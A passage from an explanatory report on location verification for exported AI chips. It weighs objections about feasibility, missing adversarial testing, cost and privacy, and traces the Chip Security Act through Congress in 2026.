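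The objection that verifying the location of AI chips may be infeasible looks weak. Bill Foster, a member of Congress who once designed chips, told Reuters that much of the necessary technology is already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately confirmed the company could do it, although Newsroom America notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about the claim.

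The objection that the approach is untested is stronger. A prototype shows that a chip can respond to a landmark, but not that the system can withstand an owner trying to deceive it. None of the works on AI chips named here reports an adversarial test on an attested accelerator. The 2010 and 2017 studies simulated dishonest owners of ordinary computers, Alpay and Alpay used cooperative hosts, and Tee and Happel tested whether they could recognise chips, not whether an attacker could impersonate one.

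Mike Borza of Synopsys, which makes chip design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that location tracking would be expensive and easy to defeat. He was mainly discussing devices that find their own location from radio signals, and chips that stop working outside an approved area. His objection applies much less to a data-centre chip that signs a short message over a connection it already has.

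Critics also raise privacy concerns, comparing location checks to the Clipper Chip, a US government proposal of the 1990s that would have given officials a way to read encrypted communications. Burga replies in AI Frontiers that a timing test reveals nothing about what the chip is doing and does not give its exact location. That is true of the timing itself, but the test still requires the chip to connect to the outside world. O'Gara and colleagues ask how the test could work in data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security. Some of the most careful honest owners might therefore have to accept a different check.

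### Deployment and legislation

Nvidia's location software remains optional, and Avellar and Grunewald report that it will debut on Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some way to reveal diversion, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this version lets the Commerce Department choose between delay tests, inspections and other methods, and gives it up to a year to impose the requirement.

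In November 2026 senators were considering adding the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip export bills, and that the text was expected within days.
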